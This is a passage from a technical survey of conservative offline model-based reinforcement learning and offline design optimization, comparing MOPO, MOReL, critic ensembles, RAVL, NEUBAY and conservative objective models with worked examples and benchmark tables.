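Let $G(s,a)$ be the expected true value of the next state under the model minus its expected true value under the real dynamics. A policy's return in the model exceeds its real return by exactly $\gamma$ times the discounted sum of $G$ along the simulated path. If the penalty $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma|G|$ everywhere, the penalized return is therefore a lower bound on the real one. Maximizing this bound gives a policy whose real return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice the other policy's total penalty. Pessimistic value iteration has a guarantee of the same form.

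The theoretical value of the weight $\lambda$ makes the penalty severe. Yu and colleagues let $u$ bound the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and set $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99. A model that puts half a percent of its probability on the wrong next states has a distance of 0.01, so the penalty is 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward. In practice, researchers tune the weight.

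*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Any unknown pair sends the simulation to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and earns $-\kappa$ at every step. Since nobody can compute the guarantee for a neural network, the practical version uses an ensemble and treats a pair as unknown if any two members' predicted next states are further apart than a threshold (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

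Suppose a delivery robot has two routes of four steps each, and $\kappa$ is 4, the largest reward. The robot's ensemble disagrees by 0.1 meters at each step of the main route, which earns 1 per step. The shortcut looks like this, with $\lambda = 2$, a MOReL threshold of 0.5 meters and no discounting:

| Shortcut step | Predicted reward | Disagreement (m) | Reward under MOPO | Reward under MOReL |
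|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2, then HALT |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | | 5.0 | 0 |

The main route totals 4 without a penalty, 3.2 under MOPO and 4 under MOReL. MOPO takes the shortcut, though it would reject it if $\lambda$ were above about 3.6. MOReL rejects the shortcut, but if the threshold were above 0.9, it would accept it and count the full 8.

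Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the graded version because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The table also shows a drawback. Step 4 looks fairly safe because the models' predictions for it nearly match, but it starts from a position on which their predictions differed one step earlier. If the robot is really somewhere else, the predicted reward of 4 is unreliable. A hard stop avoids relying on such predictions because it removes everything after the first doubtful step.

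MOReL's rollouts can therefore be much longer. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports that MOReL simulates up to 500 steps, while MOPO usually stops after one to five and uses a critic's estimate for the rest. Later work has built on both designs. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to training for real robots.

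Kidambi and colleagues bound both how much the pessimistic model can overstate a policy's return and how much return the planner can lose by halting. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the model can overstate them by up to $19{,}800\,\alpha$, apart from errors in the starting distribution. Keeping this below 10 requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0005. The loss from halting is at most 200 times the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. If it does so at step 100, the loss is at most 73, and at step 500 it is at most 1.3.

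### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble can also consist of critics, with no model of the environment. In 2021, An and colleagues introduced SAC-N, which trains $N$ critics and computes each Bellman target from the lowest of their estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a')$$

Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates deducts more where the critics disagree more. The deduction grows slowly with the number of critics, just as the optimizer's curse grows slowly with the number of candidates. With independent normal errors, doubling the deduction from 10 critics takes more than 500 critics. SAC-N needed up to 500 on the Hopper datasets. The slow growth also helps explain why taking the lowest of 20 estimates still left a large overestimate in Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

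EDAC, from the same paper, adds a loss term that discourages the critics from having the same slope with respect to the action. Their estimates then spread apart faster as an action moves away from the recorded ones, so EDAC needs only about a tenth as many critics (50 on Hopper). In Ni and colleagues' compilation of scores on 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, EDAC averages 76.0 and CQL 61.6.

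Both methods give every critic the same target. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed in 2022 that pessimism built into a shared target can even make value estimates too high. For example, suppose a network extrapolates linearly from two recorded actions, A and B, to an unrecorded action beyond A, so it predicts $2Q(A) - Q(B)$ there. Lowering the target for B by 1 then raises that prediction by 1, and the next round of targets may use it.

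One remedy is to let each critic learn from its own estimates and to subtract a multiple of the critics' spread only when training the policy. Each critic carries its own errors back through the sequence, so the spread at an early state reflects uncertainty about everything that follows. The value the policy maximizes can't exceed the critics' average.

### Errors that all members share

Disagreement measures only part of the error. If members $m_1,\dots,m_N$ predict a quantity whose true value is $y$, and $\bar m$ is their average prediction, then

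$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i-y)^2 = (\bar m - y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2$$

The last term is the disagreement. The term before it, the *shared error*, can be large when the disagreement is close to zero.

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction when they learn from the same biased data. Suppose a hospital's surgeons operated only on patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how patients looked. Five models trained on the hospital's records predict recovery scores of 72, 73, 73, 73 and 74 after surgery for a frail patient whose true score would be 60. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.6, but their average is 13 points too high. The models start from different random weights and may train on different samples of the records, but they all learn from the same surgeons' choices. Training a hundred models would measure the disagreement more precisely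 without reducing the error. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

MOPO originally measured uncertainty by the largest outcome variance that any ensemble member predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that Yu and colleagues tried only this signal, and that later work replaced it with measures of disagreement between members. Predicted variance can be high even when the model has nothing left to learn, as with a fair coin toss after a million recorded tosses. Penalizing it makes the policy avoid random outcomes, which may be desirable, but does not protect against errors the model makes because it has too little data.

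An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if its size matches the actual error. MOPO's guarantee, like that of pessimistic value iteration, needs an estimate that is never smaller than the error. Yu and colleagues assume such an estimate in their proofs but use a heuristic in their experiments. Testing whether the heuristic meets this requirement would require true outcomes for the states and actions the new policy reaches, which an offline dataset lacks.

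One can partly test an ensemble's uncertainty estimates by removing a whole region of the data, such as one hospital or the highest doses, training the ensemble on the rest, and comparing its disagreement with its error on the removed part. If errors there are typically three times the disagreement, the penalty should be at least three times larger. The test works only if the removed region resembles the one the policy will enter, and it can't detect errors in the records.

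Ni and colleagues used a simulator, so they could run a stronger check by comparing ensemble disagreement with actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 on one HalfCheetah dataset. A threshold on disagreement would therefore mostly cut off the worst predictions first, but the correlation does not show how large the error is at the threshold.

### A failure that a perfect model does not fix

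These penalties are usually explained as a way to stop the optimizer from exploiting the learned model's errors. If so, a perfect model should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. Disagreement is then zero, so every penalty based on it vanishes and the methods that share this procedure become identical. The paper compared the results with the published scores of MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, and with its own method, RAVL.

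| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

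Sims and colleagues attribute the collapse to short rollouts. Suppose the recorded states are positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, a robot moves one position per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can reach position 15 only on the fifth step, from position 10. The simulation ends there, so the robot never tries an action from position 15 and the critic never learns that position's value. But the Bellman target for the step from 14 to 15 uses that untrained value. If the value is too high, the error spreads to the values of earlier positions, and the policy learns to head for position 15.

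Unrecorded actions cause the same failure in ordinary offline Q-learning, but here the critic lacks training on a state instead of an action. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

An experiment in a two-dimensional world with a perfect model, ten-step rollouts and 30-step episodes confirmed the mechanism. Performance rose at first, then value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although this changed just 0.4% of the states sampled in training. On the benchmark tasks with a learned model, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true rewards. Reward errors would have had to reach about 100 million to explain the exploding values.

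RAVL drops the penalty on the model and, like EDAC, takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics. Unlike EDAC's critics, RAVL's train on simulated actions from the current policy, so they have data on the actions it chooses. Their estimates therefore differ mostly for states at the edge of the rollouts, and the policy can move much further from the recorded actions than it can in EDAC.

This is strong evidence against the standard explanation on these benchmarks, but not against pessimism, because RAVL is still a pessimistic method. Sims and colleagues found that the older penalties tend to be high where their critics disagree, and conclude that the penalties worked by accident. They also note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. A model of patients would have larger errors, so someone who uses one may face both model errors and the short-rollout problem. MOReL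 is probably less exposed to the short-rollout problem, since its simulations run for hundreds of steps.

### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues base their algorithm, NEUBAY, on the idea that if short rollouts cause much of the overestimation, longer ones might remove the need for a penalty. A target computed from an $H$-step rollout is the discounted sum of $H$ simulated rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the critic's estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is 100 too high raises the target by 95 with a 5-step rollout, 53 with 64 steps and 0.6 with 512.

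NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment and treats them as equally plausible. It picks one at random for each rollout and uses it throughout. The policy has memory, so it can infer from earlier results which kind of environment it is in, and it maximizes the average return across the models. The rollout ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The critic then estimates the remaining value, with no penalty for uncertainty. Layer normalization inside the models keeps the predicted states from growing without limit.

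A choice between two slot machines over 100 plays illustrates why this could beat conservatism. In the recorded data, machine 0 pays out half the time, and there are no plays of machine 1. A strong enough penalty makes the policy choose machine 0 every time. Another policy could instead play machine 1 ten times and stay with it only if it wins at least six.

| True payout rate of machine 1 | Average wins, always machine 0 | Average wins, trying machine 1 first |
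|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79 |
| Any rate equally likely | 50 | 60 |

The gain comes entirely from learning after deployment. With only one play, the average would be the same for both machines. NEUBAY relaxes the condition that makes offline optimization hard by letting the deployed policy run small experiments. In the clinic, it would try the unrecorded surgery on a few improving patients and see how they fared. Ni and colleagues recommend the method where such adaptation is acceptable and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

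On benchmarks, NEUBAY is competitive but usually not the best:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| D4RL ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

The method set the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behavior or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who can't test policies there.

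Experiments that changed one setting at a time support their account of the rollouts. Ending rollouts at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement, instead of the maximum, cut the average walking and running score from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates rose sharply. A mild penalty left the average unchanged, and a strong one lowered it to 57.4. Some tasks still needed a penalty, and on one Hopper dataset a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Long rollouts also work with pessimism. ADM-v2, a concurrent method from Ni and colleagues, simulates up to 1,000 steps, penalizes uncertainty and performs very well.

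Averaging over plausible models is a mild form of caution. Suppose plan A earns 10 in one of five models and nothing in the other four, while plan B earns 3 in all of them. An optimizer that uses only the favorable model picks A. With averaging, A is worth 2 and B is worth 3, so the optimizer picks B. This protects against errors peculiar to one model, much as Smith and Winkler's shrinkage does. But if A earned 20 in the favorable model, its average would be 4 and it would win, while a worst-case rule would still choose B. Averaging also gives no protection against an error shared by all five models. NEUBAY adds some caution by stopping simulations at the disagreement threshold and, on many datasets, by giving recorded transitions a large weight in training.

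Others found that Bayesian estimates alone were not enough. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) averages estimates from rollouts of several lengths, giving more weight to the more certain ones. When this average was used as the target, values diverged on a random-policy Hopper dataset. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented this. The rollouts were short, so the result fits both Ni and colleagues' explanation and the older one.

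*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method it calls "pessimism-free" and reports better scores than leading alternatives. The method simulates transitions with a randomly drawn model, without penalizing uncertainty. But its objective penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy and limits how far the policy may move in each update. The method is therefore conservative by the definition used here, since it penalizes actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

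Its weighting of the models is also risky because models whose predictions agree better with the current critic get more weight. When the critic overrates an action, the weighting may favor models that make the same mistake.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Ni and some of the same co-authors, extends the argument. It argues that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should leave some probability on untested actions, because an action with almost no probability is hard to recover later. This is a reasonable objection to heavy conservatism when mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick. It is weaker for someone who builds one bridge or treats a patient once.

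### Using an uncertainty estimate

The signal should match the error that worries the user most.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance of outcomes | Results that depend on luck | Confident predictions about unfamiliar inputs |
| Disagreement among environment models | Too little data on what happens next | Shared errors, and untrained values at the end of short rollouts |
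| Disagreement among critics | States and actions whose values lack training | Shared errors |
| Distance from the nearest records | Lack of data, even where all the models agree | The size of the error, and hidden causes in the records |

Combining the uncertainty signals from models and critics makes sense when the environment is hard to predict and rollouts are short. Distance from the recorded data is also worth adding because it doesn't depend on the networks disagreeing.

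A percentile of the ensemble's disagreement on recorded data is a convenient starting point for the threshold because it adjusts to the scale of each problem. It is better to compute the percentile on held-out data, since the ensemble members were all fitted to the training data and will agree too closely there. The percentile also determines how long rollouts last. If each step exceeded the threshold independently, a 90th-percentile threshold would end a rollout after about 10 steps on average, and a 99th-percentile threshold after about 100. A strict threshold therefore shortens rollouts, which can increase overestimation if a critic estimates the value at the cutoff, as happened with NEUBAY. If the cutoff has a low fixed value instead, a strict threshold just makes the policy more conservative.

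The value assigned at the cutoff should depend on the task's rewards. MOReL assigns a large negative reward, while *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout and gives zero from then on. Zero is suitably low when rewards are positive. But if every step has a negative reward, as when a robot loses a point per second until it reaches its goal, zero is better than continuing, and the policy will learn to enter uncertain states to end the rollout.

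HALT exists only in the simulation. A policy trained with it can still drift into unknown states in the real world, so the same detector should run after deployment, with a real action attached to rejection:

- **Stop.** This suits a warehouse robot that can stand still. It doesn't suit a car on a motorway or a patient halfway through a course of drugs, where stopping is itself an action whose value needs estimating.
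- **Fall back.** The behaviour policy is the natural substitute because the records show what it earns. Rejecting a plan before it starts then costs at most the improvement it would have brought. Switching midway is riskier, since the new policy may already have reached a state that the behaviour policy never visits. The detector should therefore check the predicted next state before the policy acts.
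- **Ask a person.** This works when there is time for an answer and the person knows something that the records lack, as a surgeon may see that a patient is frail. One theoretical design that plans for the worst plausible world model also hands some decisions to a human mentor.

The threshold also determines how often the person has to answer a question. If it flags 1% of steps on familiar data and the flags are independent, 63% of 100-step tasks will include at least one question, and a policy that moves away from the data will trigger more. The number of questions a person can answer carefully in a day may constrain the threshold more tightly than any statistical argument does.

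## Conservative objective models for design problems

A designer who must choose one protein, alloy or robot body has no later step at which to stop or fall back on an older policy, so any protection has to be built into the learned objective or the search. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies CQL's idea to this problem. A *conservative objective model* (COM) is trained to give low scores to the designs that a search would reach, and plain gradient ascent then searches the trained model.

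The search is worthwhile only if it can find something better than the best recorded design. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain how this is possible in *Design-Bench*, the field's standard set of test problems. Suppose a robot's speed is the sum of one contribution from its front legs and another from its back legs. The records may contain the best front legs on one robot and the best back legs on another, and a model that learns the two contributions can combine them into a faster robot. A strict rule against designs unlike those in the data would exclude it.

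### Training against the search

Training a COM repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded designs and their scores.
2. From each design, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. The endpoints are the designs that a search would reach if it used the model now, and the model probably overrates many of them.
3. Adjust the model to fit the recorded scores, lower its predictions at the endpoints and raise its predictions on the recorded designs.

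The endpoints change as the model changes, so the method recomputes them for every batch. After training, it starts from the best recorded design, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished model and outputs the result.

With $\mu$ as the distribution of endpoints, the loss is

$$\min_\phi\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f_\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f_\phi(x)]\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(f_\phi(x)-y)^2\big]$$

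This is CQL's loss with a measured score in place of the Bellman target. When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL's penalty on an action depends on that action's share of the records. An endpoint usually has no records, so how far the penalty lowers its predicted score depends on the network's shared weights.

A straight-line model with one input shows the effect of the penalty. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues rescale inputs and scores to have a standard deviation of 1, and their step size for a single continuous input is 0.05. If ordinary regression finds a slope of 0.8, then 50 steps move a design by 50 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 2 standard deviations and raise its predicted score by 1.6. The penalty lowers predictions at the endpoints relative to the starting points, which flattens the slope. At a slope of 0.45, the same 50 steps move the design in the same direction but only about half as far, by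 1.1, and raise its predicted score by 0.5. A neural network can also fit curves, so the penalty can lower its predictions in some directions and leave them unchanged in others.

The final search must use the same number of steps and the same step size as the training search, because training only lowers predictions for designs that 50 steps of that size can reach. In the straight-line model, 100 steps would double the predicted gain to 1.0. In a network, predictions beyond the 50-step region could be much less accurate, since no training example corrects them.

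The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. As in CQL's automatic version, the user instead sets a limit $\tau$ on the gap between the two averages:

$$\min_\phi\; \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(f_\phi(x)-y)^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f_\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f_\phi(x)] \le \tau$$

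The gap is the average rise in predicted score after 50 steps of gradient ascent from a recorded design. CQL's budget is in units of reward, but $\tau$ is in standard deviations of the recorded scores, so the same value can be used for many tasks. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues used 0.5 for all continuous designs, which gives the slope of 0.45 above. For discrete designs such as DNA, they used 2.0. They represented each letter by log-probabilities so that gradient ascent could change it gradually, and took steps 40 times larger than for continuous designs.

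They also varied $\tau$ on two tasks and found that larger values made the search more stable. One would expect the opposite, because the constraint permits more overestimation when $\tau$ is larger. The choice of 0.5 and 2.0 therefore seems to be based more on experience with these benchmarks than on theory.

### The 2021 comparison

The experiment covered seven Design-Bench tasks. In each of 8 trials, every method proposed 128 designs, and the benchmark scored all of them. The table gives the best score among the 128, averaged over the trials, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best design in the task's full dataset. On most tasks, the methods saw only the lower-scoring part of that dataset. CbAS, a generative method, keeps its search close to designs that resemble the data.

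| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent | Ascent on the average of 5 models | CbAS | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein (GFP) | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Short DNA that binds a protein (TF Bind 8) | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| DNA that controls protein production (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.439 |
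| Robot body (Ant Morphology) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| Robot body (D'Kitty Morphology) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Robot control network (Hopper Controller) | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 0.141 | 2.056 |
| Average | | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.699 | 0.985 |

COMs had the highest average score, 0.985 against 0.852 for the next best method, and were the only method to beat the best training design on every task. But much of the lead came from the Hopper Controller, where the score can go far above 1. On the other six tasks, COMs averaged 0.81, CbAS 0.79 and ascent on five models 0.73.

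Taking the best of 128 designs also assumes that the user can test 128 designs. The median design in each batch was much worse than the best. COMs had the highest average median too, at 0.590, but on three tasks their median design scored below the best training design (0.519 against 0.565 for the Ant, 0.386 against 0.399 for the superconductor and 0.375 against 1.0 for the Hopper). A Hopper controller picked at random from the 128 would most likely have been worse than the best one in the training data. COMs needed fewer tests than plain ascent. On the Hopper, about 55 were enough to come close to their best result, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its best result, which was lower.

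### When the penalty helps

COMs had their largest relative gain over plain ascent on Ant Morphology, scoring 0.944 against 0.293. Plain ascent's score was about half that of the best training design. Each design is a list of 60 numbers for the size, angle and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and the methods were trained on about 10,000 examples. Most combinations of 60 numbers make a poor robot. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues show that on the similar D'Kitty task, a slight turn of one leg can sharply reduce the score. Ascent can therefore leave the region of working robots in a few steps, and the data contain little evidence that it has left.

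TF Bind 8 is a much smaller problem. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the training data contain about half of them. Each sequence has 24 neighbors that differ by one letter, so most candidates have several neighbors in the data. Every candidate is also a real sequence with a measured score. The model therefore has few large errors for ascent to find, and the penalty mainly discourages useful moves. Even so, the loss from conservatism is uncertain. Plain ascent scored 0.977 and COMs scored 0.945, but the standard deviation across trials was about 0.03, and *Design-Bench* reports 0.973 for COMs on the same task.

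The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because plain ascent also beat COMs on the superconductor task, which has 86 dimensions. The difference may come from how the benchmark scores the designs. A physics simulator scores the Ant, so a robot that can't walk gets a low score. A random forest scores the superconductors. Because it averages recorded values, it can't predict a temperature below the lowest one recorded, and it may give a respectable score to a formula that nobody could make.

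The comparison with plain ascent is also not quite equal, since *Design-Bench* ran plain ascent for 200 steps and COMs used 50. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues found that an ordinary model can do well if someone picks the right number of steps, but its designs soon get worse with more steps. COMs stayed stable as the number of steps grew. Their advantage is partly that the user does not need to know when to stop, which they could learn only by testing designs.

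The penalty can also limit the search. *Design-Bench* added a task of choosing the structure of an image-recognition network. COMs scored 0.459 on it, barely above the best training design at 0.436. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model and picks designs likely to improve on the best so far, scored 1.079.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight $\alpha$, the model's average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than their average true score. This average is over starting points throughout the dataset, but the user builds the design with the highest prediction. Suppose the model underrates 127 of a search's 128 designs by 0.1 and overrates the remaining one, a poor design, by 5. The model underrates the designs by 0.06 on average, so the bound holds, but the poor design probably has the highest prediction.

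The proof assumes that the true score changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and that the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly during training. Proteins often violate the first assumption, because changing one amino acid can destroy a protein's function. The practical algorithm sets $\alpha$ through $\tau$, so $\alpha$ may never reach the size the proof requires. The search also starts from the design with the best recorded score, and if the measurements are noisy, the optimizer's curse applies to that score too.

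A user who can run some tests can measure overestimation instead of relying on the proof. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) considers a model that overestimates at most a fraction $p$ of candidates by more than a tolerance $t$. If the user selects the candidate with the highest prediction out of $N$, its true value is at least the prediction minus $t$, with probability at least $1-Np$. For $p = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 87% with 128 candidates and zero with 1,000. Confirming that $p$ is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests of random candidates, with no overestimate of more than $t$.

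Checking only the candidates the model scores highest takes far fewer tests. The user draws a pool of candidates, tests the one with the highest predicted score, and repeats with a new pool. If 59 picks in a row pass, the failure rate of such picks is below 5% with 95% confidence. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can certify the quality of the picks with fewer tests, up to a logarithmic factor. They checked a related statistic on problems where every true score was known, including a set of 15,625 neural network architectures. Across 432 fitted models, the statistic's rank correlation with the loss from trusting the model was 0.80 to 0.94 after 120 rounds of testing. For $R^2$, the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33.

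An audit is worth doing only for a model that will choose many designs, and it has to be repeated whenever the model is retrained or the candidates change. An engineer who needs one good protein and can run 59 tests should probably test 59 proposed proteins and keep the best.

### Alternatives to lowering the scores

*Generative methods* learn what plausible designs look like and restrict the search to them. CbAS (conditioning by adaptive sampling) first trains a generative model $p_0$ on the recorded designs. It then repeats a cycle: sample designs from the current generative model, weight them, and train the next generative model on the weighted samples. In round $t$, a design's weight is

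$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_t(x)}\;P\big(f_\phi(x)\ge c\big)$$

where $c$ is a target score. The probability favors designs that the learned objective rates highly. The ratio reduces the weight of designs that the current generative model produces more often than the original one did, which stops the search from drifting into regions with no data. A variant called autofocused CbAS also retrains the learned objective in each round, giving more weight to the records that resemble the designs now under consideration.

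Model inversion networks (MINs) instead train a generator that maps a desired score back to a design, so they are weakest at high scores, where they have the fewest examples.

Generative methods work well when the generative model can learn the data distribution. CbAS nearly matched COMs on both DNA tasks and the protein task, and it scored 0.876 on the Ant. It failed on the Hopper Controller, where a design is a set of 5,126 network weights and the dataset has 3,200 examples. A COM needs no generative model, and Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues used the same network structure for all seven tasks.

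*Ranking losses* train the learned objective to order designs rather than fit their scores. They penalize the model whenever it gives the better of two recorded designs the lower prediction. Ma and Zhao prove that a model's pick is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible pool if and only if the model never reverses two candidates whose true scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$. This condition covers all candidates, but a ranking loss trains the model only on recorded pairs.

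Fannjiang and colleagues attach *conformal intervals*, ranges of plausible scores computed from weighted records, to designs without changing the search. In a simplified version with a fixed model and 99 held-back records, each record has weight 1. A new design far from the data has a larger weight $w$, because the search favors it more than the original sampling did. The method treats the new design's unknown error as unlimited. A 90% interval can ignore at most 10% of the total weight, and the design's share is $w/(99+w)$. Once $w$ exceeds 11, that share is above 10% and the interval includes every possible score, which shows the user that the data can't support a prediction.

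The interval is valid for a design drawn at random from those the search proposes. If the user draws 128 designs and builds the one with the highest lower limit, the choice again favors designs whose intervals happen to be too optimistic. Conformal intervals are therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a type of search than for choosing a single design.

### How far to trust the benchmark scores

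As of 2026, *Design-Bench* is still the usual benchmark. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The paper's own method, which uses a generative model to produce sequences of improving designs, has the best average rank at 3.1, followed by a learning-to-rank method at 4.8. Such rankings depend on a scorer, called the *oracle*, because nobody makes the proposed proteins. For the protein and UTR tasks, the oracle is a neural network trained on the full dataset, so it can have the same weakness as the models whose designs it scores.

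*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the ranking of 12 design methods, including COMs, CbAS, MINs and plain ascent, depends on the oracle that scores them. When the standard oracle was trained five times with different random seeds, three different methods came first on the protein task, depending on the seed. Changing the oracle's architecture made a larger difference. GFN-AL ranked tenth under two of the architectures and first under the third.

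The oracles gave unreliable scores because the proposed sequences were unlike their training data. The UTR dataset has 280,000 sequences of 50 letters, a tiny fraction of the $4^{50}$ possibilities, and its highest score is 0.73. The oracle scored the all-A and all-T sequences higher, at 0.78 and 0.86. Surana and colleagues then trained a similar oracle on 1% of the TF Bind 8 sequences and compared its predictions with the measured scores of the rest. Its errors were especially large for the worst sequences and for the best, which are the ones a designer wants.

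They also checked whether the UTR designs were biologically plausible. A design passed if its mix of letters, its share of G and C, and its longest run of a single letter were all within the middle 99% of the recorded sequences. More than 90% of the designs from CbAS and MINs passed, compared with 64.7% from COMs and fewer than 30% from plain ascent. The BootGen method ranked first under all five UTR oracles, but fewer than 30% of its designs passed.

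In the 2021 table, COMs ranked between fifth and eighth under every UTR oracle, often below ascent methods, perhaps because the oracles overrate the implausible sequences that a conservative model avoids. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, so the task hardly separates them. Surana and colleagues suspect that protein oracles mostly learn to sort sequences into two groups, dim and bright, because the measured scores fall into two clusters. The robot tasks use simulators, which don't have this problem, so they provide better evidence for COMs than the protein and UTR tasks do.

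Kim and colleagues list realistic benchmarks among the field's main needs, but new work still relies on learned oracles. For example, *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) uses one to score its protein designs. Oracle scores can be even more misleading if the oracle also guides the search, because the search then exploits the oracle's errors and the same errors raise the final scores. To address this risk, *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a test in which a separate model, trained on part of the data, guides the search and the oracle scores only the final sequences.

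### Designs tested in hardware and in the laboratory

Conservative models have also produced results outside the benchmark. *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) presents PRIME, a method for designing chips that speed up neural networks. Engineers usually search for such designs by running a slow simulator thousands of times. PRIME instead learns from a fixed log of simulated designs and uses the infeasible ones as negative examples, which are real evidence of where its predictions should be lower. On average, its designs performed 2.46 times as well as the best in the log and 1.54 times as well as those from searches that could keep using the simulator. When designing for several applications at once, or for new ones, PRIME outperformed those searches by a factor of 1.2 and used 99% less simulation time. All these results come from simulation, not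 manufactured chips.

The most direct laboratory test of COMs used *promoters*, short stretches of DNA that switch a gene on. Gene therapies need promoters that work in diseased cells but not in others. Reddy, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization*, designed promoters for three similar lines of blood cancer cells. They had measurements for only a few thousand sequences in these cells, so they trained their network on large public datasets and then fine-tuned it. The objective was a promoter's activity in the target cells minus its average activity in the other two lines.

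During fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of ascent on this difference and applied the COM penalty to the endpoints. Because they found $\alpha$ hard to choose in advance, they trained models with six values from 0 to 0.03 and collected designs from all of them. They then used a separate ensemble to help select a varied set of designs with high predicted scores and low uncertainty.

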